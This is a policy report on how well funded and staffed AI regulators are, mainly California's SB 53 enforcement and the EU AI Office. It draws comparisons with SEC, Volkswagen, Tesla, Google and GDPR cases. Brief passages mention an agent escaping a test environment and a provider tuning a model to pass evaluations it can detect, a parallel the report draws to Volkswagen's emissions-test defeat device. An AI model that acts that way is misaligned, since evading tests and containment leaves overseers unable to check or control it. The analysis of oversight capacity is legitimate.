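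The paper says this makes distant counties 3.5 times as likely to have a restatement. That figure is wrong because the paper divides a change in the number of restating companies per county by 0.028, the share of individual companies that restated. The average county had about 0.34 restating companies (331 divided by 985), so 0.1 fewer is a reduction of roughly a third, which is still a large effect for an office that may be an hour's drive away.

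The case for treating the link as causal is that the SEC opened its last new office in 1954, so it did not choose its locations in response to the accounting scandals of the 1990s. But companies near its offices in New York, Chicago or Los Angeles may differ from other companies in ways the study could not measure. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because they miss companies that misreport and never admit it.

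Past enforcement also seemed to matter. Counties where the SEC had acted against more than two companies before 1997 had about 0.33 fewer restating companies, while one or two earlier actions had no detectable effect. Kedia and Rajgopal could not tell whether the remaining companies had learned from their neighbours or whether the SEC had already caught the county's habitual offenders.

Bonsall and colleagues compared restatements that the SEC investigated when its offices were quiet with restatements that it passed over when they were busy. The companies it passed over went on to have somewhat worse financial reporting and lower stock returns, and investors relied less on their earnings announcements. The researchers call the evidence on reporting and returns modest. The two groups also restated at different times, so business conditions could account for some of the difference.

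In *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) compared up to 53 countries by the number of securities regulators per million people and the regulator's budget relative to GDP. Canada had nearly 39 regulators per million people and Spain just over eight. They then tested whether countries with more regulatory staff and funding had larger stock markets, on the theory that investors buy more shares where the law protects them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the regulator's budget went with a near doubling of the stock market's value relative to GDP.

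Earlier researchers had measured enforcement by regulators' formal legal powers and found little connection with the size of markets. When Jackson and Roe reran that analysis, staff and budgets were statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, compared with 3 of 12 for formal powers. France had strong formal powers but a budget about a third of the international average.

These results depend partly on a few financial centres, such as Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore, with huge markets and well-funded regulators. When Jackson and Roe used a method that gives such outliers less weight, the resource measures remained significant in only half the tests. A bigger problem is that a large stock market can lead to a better-funded regulator, because the country has more investors demanding protection and more money to pay for it. Jackson and Roe expect market size and regulators' resources to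 affect each other, so the near doubling is not an estimate of what a larger budget would achieve. The data also can't be used to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of regulators' other work, such as watching markets and writing rules.

### Whether the results apply to frontier AI

Overloaded offices avoid complex cases and large, unfamiliar companies, and this finding is the most likely to apply to AI regulators because a technical case against a frontier developer involves both. The percentages are much less useful. A 10.4% reduction is meaningful when an agency chooses among hundreds of restatements, but an AI regulator may face two or three serious incidents a year and decide whether to investigate each one.

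Shortages will probably do more damage in AI, for several reasons. A securities office with dozens of investigators can move some of them between cases, while an agency with a handful of AI specialists may have to commit all of them to one. In fiscal year 2021, the SEC took an average of 22.8 months from opening an investigation to filing its first enforcement action. If a team could handle one frontier case at a time, each case took two years, and a serious incident occurred every six months, the team would investigate one incident in four.

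Private lawsuits will not make up for any shortfall in public enforcement of SB 53. Bonsall and colleagues found that even in securities law, where shareholders can sue, busy SEC offices indirectly led to fewer class actions, because private lawyers often follow the SEC's lead.

Having few defendants could also make an agency more cautious. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC was less likely to name one of the largest audit firms than a smaller one when the misconduct was equally severe, and less likely to punish the large firms harshly. Money may not be the reason, since a government that depends on a few audit firms, or a few AI developers, has other reasons to go easy on them.

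A small industry is easier to watch, however. The SEC had to choose among more than 11,000 public companies in Kedia and Rajgopal's data, whereas one analyst could read every safety framework that the frontier developers publish. Large failures, though rare, also attract publicity, which seems to prompt investigations even at stretched agencies. California, for example, sued over the Hugging Face attack. But if a developer quietly skipped a test it had promised to run, journalists might never hear of it, so there would be no publicity to prompt an investigation. Shortages of money and staff could therefore affect the inspection of safety practices much more than the response to a disaster.

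Several states can also pursue the same incident, so a developer may still face enforcement if one office has a backlog. Bonsall and colleagues found that busy SEC offices cooperated more with other agencies, but could not say whether this made up for the offices' lost enforcement.

The findings on deterrence are the hardest to apply to frontier AI developers. If distance from an SEC office matters because nearby executives know more about how the SEC works, it should matter little for frontier developers, whose lawyers follow every regulator closely. The finding that one or two past actions made no difference is also a poor guide. In a county with many companies, most executives can ignore a case against one of them, but a single case under a new AI statute would concern every frontier developer and might settle what the statute means. Its deterrent effect could be much larger than any in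 the securities data, or close to zero if the developers concluded that the agency could not afford another case.

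## Budgets, headcounts and hiring at the agencies that police frontier AI

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, has a budget of about $1.4 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. About $2.2 million of that, or 0.16%, is for enforcing SB 53. In Europe, the two AI Office units that supervise the most capable models had 71 staff between them when the office's enforcement powers began in August.

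Both figures are easy to misread. California's budget lists funded positions, whether or not the department has filled them. The AI Office's published figures cover different groups of people at different dates.

### What California funded

In September 2025, as the legislature was finishing work on SB 53, the department estimated that the law would cost it $1.1 million in 2025-26 and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section and some outside consultants. The department said it could not implement the law without new money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

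The governor's January 2026 budget proposed almost the same increase, with eight positions and $2.2 million in 2026-27, then $2.1 million a year afterwards. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March lists the request, which committee staff wanted to leave open. Staff recommended approval in the committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* also approved the request.

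The legislature almost certainly funded the SB 53 request in full, although the enacted budget's justice chapter, the California State Budget's *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch*, has no separate line for it. The chapter gives the department $13.5 million to carry out a group of recent laws, some of them about AI, including $10.4 million from the General Fund, the state's main account. The General Fund requests for such laws on the May agenda add up to $10.4 million only if SB 53's $2.2 million is included. The later years match as well. Once the temporary items expire, the enacted budget leaves $2.5 million a year from the General Fund, of which SB 53 would account for $2.1 million.

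However, the request covered only fiscal years starting in July 2026 or later, although SB 53 had taken effect in January. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, the eight positions had been in the budget for about four months, which left little time to recruit specialists.

The state's Office of Emergency Services was due to get two positions and $618,000 a year to handle developers' reports. The justice department's original estimate included setting up a reporting system and reviewing incident reports. Late amendments gave much of that work to the emergency office, but the department still asked for eight positions. The department's staff may therefore have more time for investigations than the original estimate implied.

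California turned down a much larger programme under SB 69, which would have required the department to set up an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical specialists, and report to the legislature every year. The department estimated that 28 positions and outside consultants would cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The committee blocked the bill in August 2025. Unlike the SB 53 positions, which the legislature created to implement one statute, the 28 staff could have worked on any case involving AI.

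The attorney general, Rob Bonta, went ahead with his own programme. In February 2026 he said that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Legislators were again considering a bill to require such a programme at the time. Neither the Senate's May agenda nor the Assembly's plan lists it among the department's new proposals, so Bonta may be building it from existing staff and the positions that came with individual AI laws.

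The same budget shows that California will pay for more enforcement when it sees a need. According to Eichelberger (2026), in *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff*, the department asked in May 2026 for 16 temporary antitrust positions costing $4.1 million, rising to 34 positions and $8.6 million the following year. It made the request because federal agencies had cut back on antitrust enforcement. The enacted budget provides $14.3 million for antitrust in 2026-27, which presumably covers more than these positions. This money comes from special funds, so unlike the money for SB 53, it did not compete with schools and hospitals.

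| Purpose | Date of figure | Positions | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 69, general AI expertise | August 2025 | 28 | $3.8 million, then $7 million a year | Held in committee |
| SB 53, first estimate | September 2025 | 8 | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | Replaced by the request below |
| SB 53, Department of Justice | 2026-27 budget | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Almost certainly funded |
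| SB 53, Office of Emergency Services | 2026-27 budget | 2 | $618,000 a year | Recommended in both houses |
| AB 853, the AI Transparency Act | 2026-27 budget | 4 | $1.2 million a year | Recommended in both houses |
| Online gambling enforcement | 2026-27 budget | 3 | $1.1 million a year | Funded |
| Temporary antitrust staff | May 2026 | 16, rising to 34 | $4.1 million, rising to $8.6 million | Requested; the enacted antitrust total is $14.3 million |

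### How far the money goes

The gambling team in the table gives a rough idea of what eight positions can do. It has two lawyers and a legal secretary, plus money for software, financial consultants and expert witnesses. The department expects it to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, so a case should cost between $1.7 million and $3.3 million. SB 53's budget is twice as large and could support two to four such cases at a time. A case against a frontier developer would probably cost far more, because investigators can see what a casino app does by downloading it but can't use that method to learn how a developer tests its models.

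The department spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on disputes with the federal government in 2024-25, or about $221 an hour, according to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). At that rate, $2.2 million would pay for almost 10,000 hours a year. Five people working full time on one lawsuit would use about 9,000 of those hours, leaving little time to read safety frameworks or follow up incident reports.

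Little of the money is likely to go to consultants. The temporary antitrust positions cost about $256,000 each. At that price, the eight SB 53 positions would cost $2.05 million and leave $150,000 a year for outside help. That would pay for one expert for about six weeks, at a plausible assumed rate of $600 an hour. The amount left may be higher, since some of the eight positions are for analysts and legal secretaries, who cost less than lawyers.

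The Unfair Competition Law Fund is the obvious source of extra money for a large consumer case. It collects penalties from UCL cases and pays for consumer-protection investigations and lawsuits. But the state borrowed $130 million from the fund in 2024-25 and $150 million in 2025-26 to support its general budget. In March 2026, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reported that the fund's balance was projected to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million at the end of 2026-27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027-28 but has no fixed deadline. If it repays them then, the money could arrive while the OpenAI case is in discovery, when the attorney general would need it most.

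The General Fund is not a promising alternative. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, says in *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026) that the state's deficits leave no room for new ongoing commitments. Any permanent increase for AI enforcement would probably require cuts to another programme.

Still, the attorney general can spend more on AI than the SB 53 allotment. In 2024-25 the department had about $7.5 million for litigation against the federal government but spent $20.4 million. The legislature then funded 44 positions for this work, and the 2026-27 budget includes about $28 million for it. An attorney general who thinks a case is important enough can evidently take lawyers off other work and ask for the money afterwards.

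This would be harder in an AI case. By the department's count, the federal lawsuits protected access to more than $175 billion in funding for California, so legislators had a reason to pay for them. Many also depended on constitutional questions, which the department's lawyers could argue without engineers. The department also can't move some of its money to other work. Before the gambling team existed, the section that knew most about gambling could do little about illegal online operators, because the special funds that paid for most of its staff did not cover such cases.

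### Counting the AI Office

In the autumn of 2025, the whole EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026, some time before August, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the true number was close to 140, the office had gained about 15 people instead of 35, either because it hired fewer than it planned or because others left.

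The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them at the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This fits Virkkunen's figures. If the safety unit still had just over 40 people, the compliance unit had about 30, and the other half of the office worked outside these two units. The Commission expects about 40 more positions to open in the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111 people if nobody leaves.

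| Date | Group | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Whole AI Office | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year |
| 2026, before August | Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| 2026, before August | AI safety unit | More than 40 |
| About 1 August 2026 | Safety and compliance units | 71 |
| During 2027 | Safety and compliance units | About 40 more positions expected |

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these two units alone needed at least 200 staff. They had about a third of that number when enforcement began, and would have just over half after the 2027 recruitment.

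Whether 200 is the right number depends on the workload. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that 24 providers had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by mid-2026. The two units have about three people for each signatory. Under the code, a provider whose model poses systemic risk sends the office its safety framework, and then a report on each such model by the time it goes on sale. Three people can read those documents, but they could not also investigate the provider for two years.

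The code lets providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate, provided they justify the choice. The office's staff must then judge whether each justification is sound, which takes more skill than checking a list. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that harm caused by an AI agent may result from the model, the tools connected to it and the setting in which a customer runs it. An investigator may need evidence from several companies to find out what went wrong.

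The 71 people do not work only on the most dangerous models, because the AI Office also supervises applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A large number of complaints about unlabelled chatbots could take up the time of people hired to examine safety frameworks, unless managers protect that time.

### Why hiring is hard

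Recent vacancies at the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they seem, and they compare well with academic pay. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave the Commission little room to offer more. California probably has a similar problem, since each SB 53 position has a budget of about $275,000, which also has to cover consultants.

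The Commission also takes several months to hire someone. Some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies and donates to Transformer's publisher. Senior posts have taken much longer to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the office still didn't have one the following autumn. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, apparently the same post.

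Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who have worked on frontier models in California or London. Managers feel pressure to balance hires among the 27 member states, although Baneth thought this was an unwritten political preference and not a rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that Europe had few AI specialists, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

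Governments can avoid some of these obstacles, as the UK's AI Security Institute shows. The institute is a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay more than the usual civil-service rates, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and is less bound by ordinary government procedure. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, though the two sums may cover different periods. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

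The institute's jobs are easier to advertise, however, because it has no AI statute to enforce and its researchers can spend the day testing models instead of preparing evidence for a legal decision. The AI Office can't offer that, but its legal powers, which the institute lacks, may attract people who want to influence what companies do.

Some specialists have joined despite the low pay. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research institute. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to Brussels. An agency that needs a dozen excellent specialists may find enough people willing to take a pay cut. Finding a hundred is much harder, and so is replacing them when they leave, because a few years at a regulator make a specialist more valuable to the companies it regulates.

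### Making developers pay

California usually funds its regulators by charging those they supervise. Fees from doctors, accountants and other licensed professionals cover the entire $757 million budget of its Department of Consumer Affairs, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Under SB 53, taxpayers cover the costs instead.

A ballot initiative proposed in the winter of 2025-26 would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission, funded by the frontier developers it regulates. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay a registration fee and then an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending in the state. If the registration fees didn't cover the commission's startup costs, the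 state could lend it up to $10 million.

At the full 0.5%, companies with combined Californian revenue of $4 billion would pay $20 million a year, about nine times what SB 53 gives the Department of Justice. Besides investigating violations, the proposed commission would certify developers each year, review plans for more capable systems and sometimes delay them. Enforcing SB 53 as it stands would require far less money.

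A levy's main attraction is that the regulator's budget grows with the industry and does not depend on the state's finances. But fees can also fall short. California pays for much of its firearms regulation through charges on gun purchases, and spending from the main account has exceeded revenue since 2022-23. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the account to run out of money in 2026-27 without help from taxpayers, even though the state had raised the main fee from $19 to $31.19.

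Another weakness of a levy on frontier developers is that very few companies would pay it. If one of them moved its research out of the state or lost most of its customers, the regulator could lose a large part of its income. The Legislative Analyst's Office warns that companies might change their research and investment decisions in response to the initiative. A regulator that depends on a handful of companies may also hesitate to demand anything that would cut their revenue.

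The initiative would also put civil penalties into the commission's fund, which would give the commission a reason to favor cases that could bring in fines. A fixed annual charge avoids this problem, because the agency receives the same amount whichever cases it brings.

### The developers' resources

The Department of Justice's $2.2 million for SB 53 is less than 0.5% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer can face the law's penalties. The gap is much larger for Alphabet, since Christoph's estimate that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion implies annual revenue above €300 billion.

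Alphabet is a listed company with audited accounts, so its revenue is well established. Figures for privately held developers often come from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them. Claims about training costs are even rougher. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their most advanced models, and the bill's supporters said it could be billions. Both were arguing that such companies could easily afford to comply, so they had a reason to emphasise large numbers.

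Revenue also exaggerates the imbalance in court, because a company will not spend its whole income on one lawsuit. If California put its entire SB 53 budget into one case for three years, it would spend $6.4 million. A developer with $200 million at stake, as in the invented example above, would spend about $29 million on its defence according to Posner's formula. Under the example's other assumptions, the state would have a 27% chance of winning.

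The gap in pay may matter more than the gap in legal spending. A developer can assign ten of its own engineers to explain its test systems to its lawyers. If each earns $1 million a year, their pay for three months exceeds the Department of Justice's annual budget for SB 53. The engineers also built those systems, so they already know what the state's staff would need months to learn.

### What headcounts leave out

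A headcount doesn't distinguish a legal secretary from a machine-learning researcher. Even the IT specialists among California's eight positions may manage document databases and not know how to test a model. Virkkunen said that most of the AI Office's safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That should prepare them well to investigate an agent that escapes from a test environment, but perhaps less well to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

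Seniority also matters. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had good researchers but no permanent head. A junior specialist can find a flaw in a developer's risk assessment, but someone with authority has to decide whether to start a formal case and defend that decision to the Commission's leadership. At that point, one experienced manager might have helped the unit more than five additional researchers.

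How much staff can achieve also depends on what they are allowed to see. Until August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation for information about their models and access to them. That month it gained the power to compel both, so the same 71 people could do far more. The UK institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's whole safety unit, but no comparable law lets it demand a developer's records.

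Finally, agencies can borrow people. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office. California's attorney general can call on lawyers from the antitrust and cybercrime sections of the state's Department of Justice. But borrowed staff have other jobs, and a serious cyberattack by an AI agent would probably keep ENISA's specialists busy when the AI Office needed them.

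## How agencies fared in other technically demanding cases

Agencies have taken on several much richer companies whose products few outsiders understood. American regulators exposed emissions-cheating software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, pushed Tesla to change its driver-assistance system and won a monopoly case against Google. European regulators have a weaker record against large technology companies, although the European Commission has recently begun to impose large fines. These cases suggest that an agency can start a technical case with evidence gathered by others, but needs its own specialists to judge whether the company has fixed the problem.

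### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before selling a car in the United States, carmakers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, that it meets emission limits and obtain the agency's certificate. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but could emit up to 40 times as much on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during them. One clue was the position of the steering wheel, because nobody steers during a laboratory test. Federal law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

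The EPA and California's pollution regulator, the California Air Resources Board, both had testing laboratories, but repeating the official test would not have revealed Volkswagen's software, which recognised that test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-governmental International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions in ordinary use and found them far too high. In announcing the violations, the two agencies acknowledged that this work had prompted their investigation (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

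High emissions did not prove cheating, since a faulty part could also cause them, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. Government engineers had to rule out the innocent explanations. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, according to the timeline in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agencies had unusual leverage because cars with defeat devices cannot get a certificate, so the EPA could keep new diesels off the market without first winning a lawsuit.

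The engineers were useful again when Volkswagen proposed a repair. The EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* reports that California rejected the company's recall plan for its two-litre diesels in January 2016, and that the EPA agreed. An agency without engineers would have had little basis for refusing. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes the following year and paid billions of dollars in penalties.

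The outside researchers needed only a few cars, some measuring equipment and a road. Researchers can test a released AI model in much the same way, by paying for access, but they can't examine a developer's internal experiments this way. The case also helps explain why the Commission can make an AI provider switch off logging during an evaluation, since a provider that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

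### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Fortune (2022) reported that the driver, not the manufacturer, was therefore liable, which made Tesla a difficult legal target. In an investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had concluded after 2016 that cars with the technology crashed 40% less often. Any such figure depends on how far the cars travelled with and without the system, and the agency had to rely on Tesla for those distances.

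NHTSA opened another investigation in 2021 and expanded it in June 2022. It asked whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary with which the agency closed the case, investigators analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489 of them because the data was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

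- in 211, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard;
- in 145, it left the road in slippery conditions;
- in 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The agency's specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, assessed Autopilot, and investigators drove the cars and compared them with competitors' models. They concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it too much and did too little to check that they were watching the road. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency did not need to reverse-engineer Tesla's software to reach these findings, because the question was how drivers behaved.

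The agency needed crash data and could not have got enough from the public. Only 12 of the 467 crashes appeared in drivers' complaints to its investigators. Media reports and mandatory company reports covered 421, mostly because the agency had ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla supplied information on 259, many of which also appeared in the other sources. SB 53 requires reports of far fewer kinds of incident, so California's attorney general should not expect comparable data.

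After NHTSA had spent more than two years establishing the defect, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened a new one the same day to check whether the changes worked. Less than two weeks later, its investigators told Tesla they could find no difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the update, Fortune (2024) reported. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

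Companies generally had to report a crash within one or five days of hearing about it, but NHTSA found that Tesla had submitted many reports several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). The agency demanded more information in a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Its Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division had discovered the delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date of the report, which takes little technical skill.

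Government auditors had been criticising NHTSA's investigations for years. In *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (2014), the Transportation Department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, told Congress that his office had issued three audits of the agency's defect work since 2002. The next audit, in 2015, found weaknesses in the agency's data analysis, staff size, training and use of its powers over carmakers, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

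In May 2023 the inspector general's office reported on a sample of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigations from 2018 to 2021. The agency had missed its own deadlines or departed from its own procedures more than 90% of the time, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take* adds that the agency lacked an integrated computer system for its investigations, though it had made progress in modernising its data analysis.

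Carscoops mentioned the audit alongside the slow Autopilot investigation, but the auditors' sample ended in the year that investigation began, so there is little basis for blaming one on the other. An investigation into airbag inflators, a much older technology, took about eight years, so unfamiliar software can't fully explain NHTSA's delays. The agency told Carscoops that it had already made most of the improvements the auditors recommended.

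### United States v. Google

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. They accused it of illegally protecting its monopoly in online search by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make Google the default search engine. Another 38 states and territories brought a similar suit, and the court combined the two.

The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) shows how much work its case against Google involved. The two sides finished gathering evidence in June 2022. The trial in 2023 lasted ten weeks, with 48 live witnesses, recorded testimony from another 40, and 4,598 exhibits. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, held a three-week hearing on remedies in spring 2025 and entered his final judgment that December, more than five years after the suit began.

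The department's Antitrust Division could afford such a case. In fiscal year 2024 it had $225 million and 910 positions, 444 of them for lawyers, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2025 Budget Request At A Glance* (2024). Its budget was about a hundred times what California gave its justice department for SB 53. But Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, more than a hundred times the division's budget. The division also had to fund other large cases, including one over Google's advertising technology and one against Apple.

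There seems to be no public figure for the cost of the search case alone. The cover of the 2026 appeal brief lists 12 federal lawyers, and the states have their own. California's entire SB 53 team has eight people. PPC Land reports that Google's opening brief came from three large law firms.

The government got some of its expertise in the Google case by hiring the economist Michael Whinston. He testified three times and was the trial's last witness, according to *United States v Google*, an account by the consultancy Bates White. He explained to the judge which products competed with each other, how much market power Google had and how its contracts affected competitors. An agency with enough money can hire such a witness for one case, but its own staff still have to know what to ask.

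Much of the proof was in the contracts, which a lawyer can read. It was harder to show that the contracts had kept competitors' search engines from improving. Search engines learn from what users type and click, so one with few users improves slowly. The judge found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect as much. Making that comparison required an understanding of how search engines learn, but a judge can follow it without training in computer science.

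Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, and kept doing so for several years after it was legally required to preserve them. The government still won, because the contracts survived and companies such as Apple had copies. In a case about safety testing, the developer might hold the only record of what its model did, so the government could lose if those logs were deleted.

The remedy was much narrower than the government wanted. Judge Mehta banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with competitors, and to supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban might hurt the companies that receive the money. The Department of Justice called the remedies significant, while Bloomberg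 Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the limits on Google's contracts as modest.

Technology also changed during the case. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google. By 2025 the judge thought generative AI companies could threaten Google's position, and he treated their financial strength as a reason to let Google's payments continue. A five-year case against a frontier developer would probably end with a ruling about models the company had long since replaced.

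Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government appealed the following month. It still wants the payment ban but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. By 21 October the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

Supervision will take more technical work. The judgment creates a Technical Committee to advise the government on, for example, which competitors should receive Google's data and how they must protect it. The division may have fewer specialists by then. It argued in the Department of Justice's *FY 2025 Performance Budget Congressional Justification (CJ) Submission* (2024) that it needed significant investment in technologists and data scientists, and asked for 993 positions. It repeats the argument in the department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget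 Congressional Submission* but asks for only 776. That would mean 2% fewer lawyers than in 2024 and 27% fewer other staff, a group that includes economists and paralegals as well as technical staff.

The case also needed political support for longer than one presidential term. The first Trump administration filed it, the Biden administration tried it, and the second Trump administration adopted most of the remedies the Biden administration had proposed. A state attorney general's case could similarly pass to a successor, who might have campaigned on different priorities.

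### European data protection

National authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters normally leads the case. Ireland therefore leads cases involving Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft.

For *Europe's enforcement paralysis*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), Ryan and Toner (2021) asked data protection authorities how many technology specialists they employed. The authorities reported 293, or 9.7% of their 3,014 staff. Only five EU countries had more than ten specialists, and 15 had four or fewer. These figures overstate the authorities' capacity to investigate, because they include people who worked on technology policy, research and certification and may never have investigated a company.

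Ireland's data protection authority was responsible for 164 cases of Europe-wide importance but had sent its European counterparts only four draft decisions in three years. Spain's had sent 41 on a smaller budget (€15.8 million, against Ireland's €19.1 million). Ireland's cases involved some of the world's largest companies, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but the difficulty of those cases can't easily explain a tenfold difference on its own.

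The Irish regulator replied that it had resolved more than 600 of the 1,200 cross-border complaints it had received, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR*. That figure and the 98% in the title can both be right, since a regulator can settle a complaint about one person's data without deciding whether the company's business model is lawful. The regulator also said that no authority could have every technical skill in-house, and that it had arranged to buy over €2 million of specialist help from five companies.

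In 2020 Johnny Ryan, who co-wrote the 2021 report, was working for Brave, a browser company that competes with Google. Brave (2020) argued that governments had failed to give the authorities technical staff and budgets for major legal battles. ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* summarised Brave's argument that authorities hesitated to act even when wrongdoing was clear, because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court. Critics later became less convinced that money was the problem.

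The authorities' combined budget roughly doubled between 2016 and 2023, to about a third of a billion euros. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) concluded that a lack of funding did not appear to be the main cause of weak enforcement. It pointed instead to the Irish regulator, which delivered few draft decisions in major cases and was often overruled by other European regulators to impose tougher measures. ICCL also found that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an "amicable resolution", Agence Europe reports.

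The fear of losing in court may also have been exaggerated. Courts upheld most of the data-protection decisions that companies appealed, according to JD Supra's *EDPB Reports on EU Data Protection Authorities’ Resources and Enforcement Actions*. However, cautious authorities would have issued mainly decisions they expected to survive an appeal.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission itself supervises these platforms, as it does the most capable AI models. It opened its first formal proceedings under the act in December 2023, against Elon Musk's social network X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million.

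The largest fine so far is the €550 million that the Commission imposed in July 2026 on AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Commission had opened the case 28 months earlier, in March 2024 (Pala, 2026, *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products*). In June 2025, it sent its preliminary findings and accepted the company's promises to improve some of its systems (ETV Bharat, 2026, *EU Hits Aliexpress With A Record 550 Million-Euro Fine*). If an AI Act case opened in autumn 2026 moved at the pace of the X and AliExpress cases, it would end in a fine around the winter of 2028-29.

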